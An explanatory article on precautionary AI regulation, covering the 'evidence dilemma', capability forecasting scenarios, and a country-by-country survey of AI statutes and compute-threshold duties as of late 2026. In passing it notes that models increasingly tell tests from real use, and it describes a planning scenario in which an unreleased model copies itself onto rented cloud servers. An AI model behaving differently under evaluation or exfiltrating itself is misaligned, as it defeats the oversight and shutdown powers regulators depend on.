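# Precautionary Regulation of AI Under Uncertainty About Future Capabilities

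## Making rules for AI before its abilities are known

Precautionary regulation of AI means adopting rules before anyone has observed the abilities or harms that the rules address. Nobody, including developers, can confidently predict what the next few generations of AI systems will be able to do. Legislatures must therefore either write rules for something they cannot yet examine or decide what they will wait for before acting.

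In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments and drew on more than 100 experts. Being unable to rule out some help does not show that a model can guide a novice through the whole process. A legislature could still act now by requiring every developer to test for that ability and withhold any model that has it, or it could rely on the companies' own safeguards until someone demonstrates the danger.

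### Models, capabilities and the timing of law

The models in question are general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology, so the ability a legislature fears comes with abilities that hospitals and laboratories want. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time, so a frontier model of two years ago may be unremarkable today.

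Capability here means what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It is hard to write into a statute. Bengio and colleagues define it relative to specific conditions, which can change after a developer has finished training the model. Giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer can improve its performance, as can adding software around it. Some abilities also appear abruptly. Models got sharply better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew. A test on the day of release can therefore understate what users will later get a model to do.

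Law can deal with a dangerous capability before or after it causes harm. A rule that applies beforehand can require a company to run a test, report a result or withhold a model from release, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Liability applies after harm occurs. Tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and victims can seek compensation under them. The prospect of paying gives a company some reason to take care in advance, but a court acts only once there is a victim and a claim. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility for harm from a general-purpose model is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed the application and the user, and that outsiders often lack the information to trace a harm to any one design choice. In the weapon example, the damage from an epidemic could also exceed anything the attacker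 or the developer could pay.

### How capable, when, and with what effect

People who call the future of AI uncertain may mean that we don't know how capable it will become, when that will happen, or what the consequences will be. A law can rest on a wrong assumption about any one of these even if its assumptions about the others are right.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI ability in 2030, developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the lowest, progress stalls, and systems still need people to give detailed prompts and check their work. If progress slows, systems become useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they can complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In the highest scenario, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. Each scenario comes with a historical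 parallel. Passenger aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, whereas DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020, so rapid progress alone does not show whether a technology will keep improving or level off. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports the OECD's view that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. Rapid progress during 2026 has made a stall less plausible, but it does not show how far AI abilities will rise.

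People who agree that a capability will come can still differ by decades over when. Estimates can also change quickly. When AI researchers were asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. Much smaller errors matter for legislation. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so a capability that arrives two years earlier than expected may arrive while the bill is still in committee.

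Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a system first has an ability, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between stages have sometimes been long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains appeared in productivity across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months.

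The gap works differently for the biological weapon. Making one takes materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, and it is hard to judge how much those needs still hold back someone who has good instructions. A model could do very well on written tests of virology and barely change the real danger. But this harm does not require mass adoption, since a single user might be enough. Sarma and colleagues therefore argue that safety and security measures should follow developments in capability, while policy on jobs and education can follow observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

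These distinctions affect what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 policy exercises on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can). The participants' advice varied greatly with how they defined the term and how much warning they expected.

### Two policies and their errors

Regulating in advance means adopting rules before anyone has observed the capability or harm they address. Waiting for evidence means holding back new rules until someone has shown the capability or harm to a stated standard, and people disagree about how high that standard should be. Existing law still applies during the wait, so a company that sells a defective product or helps a criminal can still be taken to court even if no statute mentions AI.

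The typical mistake in regulating early is to make a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. The danger never arrives, or it arrives in a form the rule does not cover. Meanwhile, developers have spent money on tests and had their work delayed, and the public has gone without products that developers would otherwise have built. Winter and Bullock (2026) give an example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay arguing for a particular strategy of AI governance. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock add that regulatory regimes tend to persist, so a legislature may struggle to repeal a rule that no longer serves a purpose.

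Regulators who wait for evidence tend to make the opposite error, missing a danger and making a rule only after the harm has occurred. Winter and Bullock also give an example of this, although they lean toward light regulation. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock judge that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law and might have caused significant harm. That harm is hypothetical, but the example shows a real gap in the law.

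A badly aimed rule can make both errors at once. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. That figure excludes earlier research, so the comparison somewhat understates DeepSeek's costs. Still, the threshold would have exempted the kind of model the bill was meant to cover, while binding companies that had simply spent more.

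### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these errors the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers face it when they must decide about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence of its benefits or risks. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The definition includes missing evidence about benefits, which is easy to overlook when people discuss only the dangers.

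The dilemma arises because evidence about what AI models can do arrives more slowly than the capabilities themselves. If a government could learn exactly what a model could do, and what people would do with it, within a week of the model's completion, waiting to regulate would do little harm. Several things prevent this. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private. Good test results do not reliably predict behaviour in ordinary use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good result less reassuring. Weapons capabilities are harder still to assess, because a thorough test may require asking the model to do some of the dangerous work, and much of the relevant research is classified.

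Work on the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. In a note added at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought such a result out of reach. The series then needed two interim updates before its second edition, because a yearly report could not keep up with AI progress.

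That first edition described the dilemma in similar terms but put the danger of waiting more starkly. Bengio wrote that if capabilities leap suddenly, delay could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. By the time proof arrived, there might be no remedy left. Whether AI does leap in this way is an empirical question.

The 2025 edition also described a possible way to ease the dilemma, through early warning systems and risk management frameworks that companies and governments were developing. Some of these call for specified safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests find that a model can help a novice build a weapon, the developer must restrict access to it. Other frameworks require the developer to produce evidence of safety before release. When tests are inconclusive, as they were in 2025, a developer can release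 the model under a rule that waits for evidence of risk, but not under one that requires evidence of safety. Neither edition recommends a policy, and the dilemma as they state it does not settle which error is worse.

### Preparing and restricting

Besides restricting AI now or waiting, a legislature can prepare by giving the state the people, information and legal powers it would need if it later decided to limit what developers may build or release. A government can do much of this without limiting anyone. It can hire biologists and engineers who know how to test a model, set up secure channels for receiving sensitive results, and settle which official may order a model withdrawn and on what grounds.

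Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on this difference. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while spending almost without limit on the capacity to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with industry self-regulation and with restricting frontier models until their developers can prove them safe. The argument for starting now is that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Someone who thinks most AI rules are premature could still accept this argument for early preparation.

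Officials can plan parts of their response to an AI crisis without forecasting when it might happen. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult and what powers it would need to stop the model, such as access to the cloud companies and authority to order a shutdown. In a small pilot, the researchers also rated 13 of 65 possible government powers and skills against a range of imagined crises. They found that responses to biological and cyber crises could draw partly on existing institutions, but responses to a loss of human control over an AI system could rely on them much less. No item had more than two ratings, and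 the researchers treat the results as tentative.

Governments can also prepare for the wrong threat. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19. They recommend testing plans against many different scenarios, including unlikely ones. Britain's national security risk assessment currently leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

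Preparing for AI is harder to distinguish from restricting it when the government needs information that only companies hold. A requirement to report test results imposes an obligation on developers, even though it leaves them free to build and release what they like. Winter and Bullock consider the burden trivial. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. They concede that outside audits would be somewhat more burdensome, and that forcing companies to publish trade secrets would hinder innovation. They also accept that a government might have to move from preparation to restriction if highly capable systems were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

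## Which countries have laws specific to AI

An AI-specific law is a binding rule that applies to a product or practice because it uses AI. For example, a statute is AI-specific if it makes developers of hiring software keep records and test for bias because the software uses AI. A statute against discrimination in hiring is general law, since it applies whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. At the end of 2026, most countries still had no AI-specific statute.

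Countries fall roughly into five groups. The members of the European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI statutes with penalties. Japan and Taiwan have framework statutes, which set goals and create official bodies but impose few or no penalties. China and many US states have binding rules for particular uses of AI but no general AI statute. Brazil has a bill before its legislature, and Canada had one that lapsed. The UK, India, Singapore and, for now, Australia rely mainly on guidance and general law.

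| System | In force | Scope | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2024, with duties starting in stages until August 2028 | AI systems by level of risk; general-purpose models | EU AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Bans and general-purpose model rules apply; high-risk duties do not yet |
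| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | High-impact and generative AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $21,000) | Grace period without fines ends in January 2027 |
| Vietnam | 1 March 2026 | AI systems by level of risk | Ministry of Science and Technology | Penalties for breaches | In force |
| Kazakhstan | January 2026 | AI systems by level of risk | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Administrative fines | In force |
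| Japan | 2025 | Research, development and use of AI | AI Strategy Headquarters, under the prime minister | None | In force |
| Taiwan | Passed December 2025; sources differ on the date of promulgation | Principles for government policy on AI | National Science and Technology Council | None | In force |
| China | From 2022, rule by rule | Recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Depends on the data or security law breached | In force |
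| US states | Varies | Particular uses, such as automated decisions and synthetic images | Often the state attorney general | Varies; $500,000 per violation under one Minnesota law | Many in force; some under challenge in court |
| Brazil | Not in force | AI systems by level of risk | None yet | None yet | Passed by the Senate, pending in the lower house |
| Canada | Never in force | AI in the private sector | None | None | Lapsed in 2025 |
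| UK, India, Singapore | No general AI statute | Guidance and general law | Existing regulators | Set by general law | No general AI statute |
| Australia | No general AI statute | Guidance and general law | Existing regulators | Set by general law | New regulator announced |

### The European Union's levels of risk

The EU's AI Act covers companies and public bodies anywhere in the world if people use their AI systems in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* of the EU, South Korean and Japanese statutes lists duties for developers, importers, distributors and organisations that use AI.

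Those duties vary with the risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

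A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a surgical robot, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The developer of a program that sorts CVs, for example, will have to run a risk management system, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The employer will have to tell workers before using it.

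Below that level, the Act mostly requires disclosure. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else, such as spam filters, is classed as minimal risk and has no such requirements.

The risk levels in the EU's AI Act depend on what people use a system for, and only indirectly on how capable it is. The same language model may be minimal-risk when it suggests recipes and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. A legislature can list high-risk uses without forecasting AI progress, because the list depends on which decisions matter most in people's lives. But a model with no fixed purpose is hard to classify this way. The Commission's 2021 proposal, published more than a year before ChatGPT's release, dealt only with levels of risk. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties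 for providers of the most capable ones.

The EU also added the ninth ban late, in response to harm that people had already suffered. A company may still develop the technical ability to generate such images, but it may not put a system on the market that is intended to generate them, or one that foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

The AI Act binds all 27 EU member states directly, but they can add rules. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a March 2026 survey of 178 countries by a consumer technology website, describes Italy as the first EU country to approve a comprehensive AI law, although the law only supplements the AI Act. An earlier, narrower Greek law has required employers since 2022 to inform staff and applicants before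 using AI that influences decisions about them.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve, among other things, an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to specify how much accuracy is appropriate and how to measure it. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

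In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared that month, while the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead, which does not give them the same legal presumption.

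The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties were due to start. Duties for systems on the list of sensitive uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year late.

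In the recitals, which explain a regulation's purpose, the European Union blamed the delay on missing standards and on member states' slowness in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. It reasoned that starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth.

The delay also gives companies more time to qualify for a permanent exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Most AI products change often, so the exemption probably matters more for AI built into durable equipment than for software updated every month.

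Other parts of the Omnibus reduced the Act's requirements. Companies must take measures to support AI knowledge among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Machinery is now mostly covered by the EU's machinery rules instead of the Act, and the Commission must amend those rules to give a similar level of protection. The narrower definition of a safety component excludes software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient.

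The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the Omnibus postponed them without fixing this. This seems right for the main duties, most of which are unchanged except for their dates. The new dates will not shift automatically if the remaining standards are late again, so the EU would then face the same choice a second time. The narrower definitions are a real change, though, because they permanently remove some products from the high-risk rules.

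The delay happened because the EU misjudged how long committees and national governments would take, not because of AI progress. Software for sorting CVs and scoring borrowers was already in wide use when the Commission proposed the law. People who oppose regulating in advance can sometimes use the episode to support their case, since the EU passed the law before anyone had worked out how to comply with it.

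### South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Most of its duties concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, plan how to explain the results, protect users and have a person oversee the system. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative systems produce. The Act does not ban any use of AI outright. Like the EU's AI Act, it applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the domestic market.

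The largest fine under Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU's maximum fine is more than 1,700 times as high, by the Future of Privacy Forum's currency conversions. The Korean fine is trivial for a large developer, and the ministry's power to suspend a dangerous service is a much stronger threat.

Korea has not yet begun to impose even those small fines. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (김, 2026) reports that the government suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year, until January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer suspension. It argued that the transparency rules were unclear and that the government had not yet settled the detailed duties for high-impact AI. One developer feared having to build a system to the provisional criteria and then rebuild it when they changed. In a survey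 presented in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a compliance plan and were working on it. The employers have an interest in delay, but their complaint closely resembles the reasons the EU gave for its own postponement.

The Korean law also promotes AI. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases, and provide support for people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

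Vietnam has replaced its first AI rules. In June 2025 its National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included provisions on AI, which took effect at the start of 2026. A separate Law on Artificial Intelligence superseded those provisions on 1 March 2026. Both laws classify AI systems by risk, but according to Comparitech, only the second provides for penalties for companies that break it.

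Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, follows the EU's approach in less detail. It forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, infers their emotions without consent or gives them social scores, and it requires labels on synthetic images, audio and video. It also requires AI systems to be energy-efficient but sets no efficiency standard. Because the wording is so open, much depends on how the ministry applies it.

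### Statutes that mainly promote AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to write a national plan and guidelines in line with international standards. Companies must cooperate with government measures. If they do not, the government can name them publicly but cannot fine them. The Act sets no risk levels, bans no uses, and applies mainly within Japan.

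The Japanese statute prepares the government more than it restricts developers. Reputation may matter a good deal to a Japanese company that sells to the public, but it matters less to a foreign developer that releases a model online and has no office in the country.

Taiwan's legislature passed an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025. It sets principles such as transparency, safety and human autonomy, and directs ministries to review their own rules in light of them. The Act would therefore affect companies mostly through what those ministries do next.

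El Salvador and Peru are also closest to this group. El Salvador's 2025 law created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to promote the technology, and the law has no list of unacceptable practices. Claudia Ortiz, a member of the country's legislature, pointed out that only one provision deals with the ethical use of AI. Peru passed its law to promote AI in July 2023, a year before the EU published the AI Act. In September 2025 its government issued a detailed regulation under that law that sets out prohibited and high-risk uses, which brings Peru somewhat closer to the European model.

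### China's separate rules

China has regulated AI one application at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (roughly, deepfakes and other synthetic media) in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI services in August 2023. Labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025. The generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU took far longer to amend its draft AI Act and bring it into effect.

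China writes its AI rules for particular kinds of service. Article 10 of the generative AI measures, for instance, requires providers to state whom a service is for and take steps to keep minors from becoming addicted to it. Penalties generally come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. This approach lets regulators respond quickly, but only to products they have already seen. The rules for companies are strict, but Comparitech notes that China has placed no meaningful limits on police use of AI.

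### The United States and its states

The United States has no general federal AI statute. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 civic explainer from Addicting Info, describes how the states have written their own laws instead.

The US Constitution divides the power to regulate AI between Congress and the states. Congress may legislate only under the powers the Constitution lists, but one of these, the power over commerce between states, is broad enough to cover most of the AI industry. The states keep a general power to protect health, safety and consumers. A valid federal law overrides any state law that it conflicts with or expressly displaces, which is called preemption. Until Congress acts, a state can regulate AI within constitutional limits, such as the protection of free speech and the bar on unduly burdening trade between states.

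The US Congress has passed laws on narrow AI issues. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of a person without their consent. Federal agencies also use older powers. In late 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and child privacy law, ordered seven companies with AI chatbots to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The government has also sought access to the most capable models before release, under an arrangement it describes as voluntary.

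US state laws on AI cover many subjects. Utah requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Montana, South Dakota, New Jersey and Kentucky regulate synthetic content. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers giving official notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulation since 2016 than any other state.

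Colorado went furthest towards a general AI statute and then retreated. Its 2024 law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law in April 2026. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October, while the state's attorney general prepared detailed rules for the new law.

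President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. His executive order of December 2025 objected to excessive state regulation and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized the many headlines reporting that Trump had blocked these laws, because a president has no power to do so. An executive order can direct federal agencies to act against a state law, but only Congress or a court can displace one.

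Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The administration continued to press them in July with a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

The clearest court result so far concerns Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic images that show intimate parts absent from the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. According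 to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling keeps the ban in force but leaves largely open how far the Constitution lets states regulate AI.

Congress could override state AI laws, and members have drafted bills to do so. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Neither draft became law. By 4 December Trahan had revised the House bill, and none of the three major proposals then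 before Congress would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. At the end of 2026 the state laws therefore stand, except where a court or the state itself has suspended them.

A company that sells across the country has to follow every state's AI laws. This is the administration's main complaint, and it has some force, since fifty definitions of an automated decision would be expensive to track. But different rules in different states also produce evidence about what works, and Colorado could repeal its first AI law without waiting for the rest of the country.

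### Bills that have not become law

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338, which would regulate AI, in December 2024, but it still needs approval from the lower house and the president. The bill would impose duties according to whether a system's risk is excessive or high, much as the EU does. It would go further than the EU on copyright by letting authors and artists demand payment from developers who train AI on their work, or refuse to let them use it.

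Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated AI in the private sector but not in government, which was one of the criticisms. Parliament never properly debated the proposed amendments, and the bill died in 2025. In Argentina, one AI bill expired the same year and another stalled. Comparitech counted 47 countries working on national AI legislation in March 2026. Going by these examples, quite a few of those efforts will produce no law for years, if ever.

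### What general law does without an AI statute

India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that rely on its existing laws on information technology and data protection. Singapore has offered companies a voluntary governance framework since 2019. Australia also relies on general law, including online safety rules under which chatbot providers should take reasonable steps to keep users safe. However, its government announced a new regulator for frontier AI safety in November 2026.

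The UK shows how much general law can cover. Suppose a company there offers the public a companion chatbot. The Online Safety Act applies to many such services, and Comparitech notes that it requires providers to use proportionate measures, such as checking users' ages, to keep children away from pornography and encouragement to self-harm. If the company collects what users tell the chatbot about their health, data protection law governs what it may do with the information, and the Information Commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. If it advertises the chatbot as a qualified therapist, it breaks consumer law against misleading claims. A user injured by the company's carelessness can sue for negligence.

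Those data protection fines are hundreds of times larger than any fine in South Korea's AI statute, so a country without an AI law is not necessarily more lenient with AI companies. General law deals well with harms that resemble old ones, such as a false advertisement or a leaked medical record, but none of the laws in this example would require a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Buza and Santos (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that a UK parliamentary committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in November.

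Countries in this group also have a few narrow AI-specific rules. The UK, for example, legislated in 2025 against creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

### Why counts of AI laws differ

Comparitech found that comprehensive AI legislation applied in 33 of 178 countries, or about 19%, in March 2026. Of those 33, 27 are EU members covered by a single statute. Outside the EU, such legislation applied in 6 of 151 countries, or about 4%, which brings the total to seven statutes.

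The survey focused on national legislation written for AI or digital technology. It left out state laws, so the United States counts as having none, even though an AI company in California faces more binding AI rules than one in El Salvador. It also left out older general laws and most amendments to existing statutes. The other 145 countries are therefore not free of AI regulation. Comparitech also found laws addressing deepfakes in 35 countries and laws protecting children from harmful effects of AI in 40, both higher than its count of comprehensive laws.

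"Comprehensive" is the hardest term to apply. Comparitech does not list the six countries outside the EU in one place, but its discussion of police and military exemptions indicates that they include South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, China and El Salvador. China has several separate regulations and no general statute, and El Salvador's law is mostly promotional. A stricter definition would exclude both countries, while a looser one would add Japan and Peru. Comparitech also mistakenly files China's rules on deep synthesis under the EU, so each entry in its survey of 178 legal systems needs checking against the law itself.

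Claims about which country came first vary with the laws and dates counted. The European Commission calls the AI Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI, which is true only if Peru's 2023 law is not comprehensive. South Korea's statute is known at home as the world's second. It was passed before Japan's but came into force later, so its place depends on which date is used and whether Japan's law, which has no penalties, counts.

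The totals would change again if a country counted only once its authorities could fine companies for breaking its general AI statute. South Korea would drop out until at least January 2027. The EU would still count because of its bans, transparency rules and chapter on general-purpose models, but the high-risk duties that make up much of the Act do not apply yet.

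## Legal duties triggered by the most capable models

Most AI-specific laws deal with familiar uses, such as ranking job applicants or making deepfakes. A few apply to a model because it is among the most capable of its time, whatever its developer or users plan to do with it. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have passed rules of this kind. All four rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra legal duties. A developer can owe these duties before anyone has found a dangerous ability in the model.

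### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the Act's definition. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Because reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, the rules can apply before any harm has occurred.

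High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU could write this rule without predicting what future models would be able to do, since the standard rises as the field advances. A model could therefore in principle leave the category without changing, once newer models have overtaken it.

Applying a relative standard requires evidence about a model's capabilities, which is often missing just after training, so the law includes a shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. On its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, the Commission can also designate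 a model below this threshold if it matches the leading models in what it can do or in its impact.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules. The two weeks can start as soon as it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold. Companies generally plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice may be due before the developer has a finished model to test. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer so. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that put off its safety work while waiting for an answer could already be in breach.

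Article 55 imposes four duties on developers. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Developers who release a model openly, for anyone to download, are exempt from some of the paperwork for ordinary general-purpose models, but not from these four duties.

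These duties are mainly process rules, which govern how developers work and what they disclose. A substantive rule would limit what they may build or release. The closest Article 55 comes to such a rule is the duty to reduce risks, but the article gives no figure for acceptable risk.

### Precaution in the Code of Practice

Much of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025. That month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they meet their legal duties in another adequate way.

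The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's commitments and its recitals, which refer to the precautionary principle by name. The term covers a family of principles under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Signatories recognise that the principle is particularly important for systemic risks where data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research and development when identifying risks.

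This is a fairly mild form of precaution. A company has to consider where trends are heading when it lists its model's dangers, but the recital does not require it to stop because a trend looks bad.

The commitments are more demanding because, for the main systemic risks, a signatory has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at models that save a trained virologist some time, and a higher tier at models that can guide a novice through the whole process. Before any of its models reached a tier, the company would have to write down which safeguards that tier requires.

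The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories considered combining their forecasts into one for the whole industry. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether its procedures are adequate for the models it expects to develop over the following 12 months.

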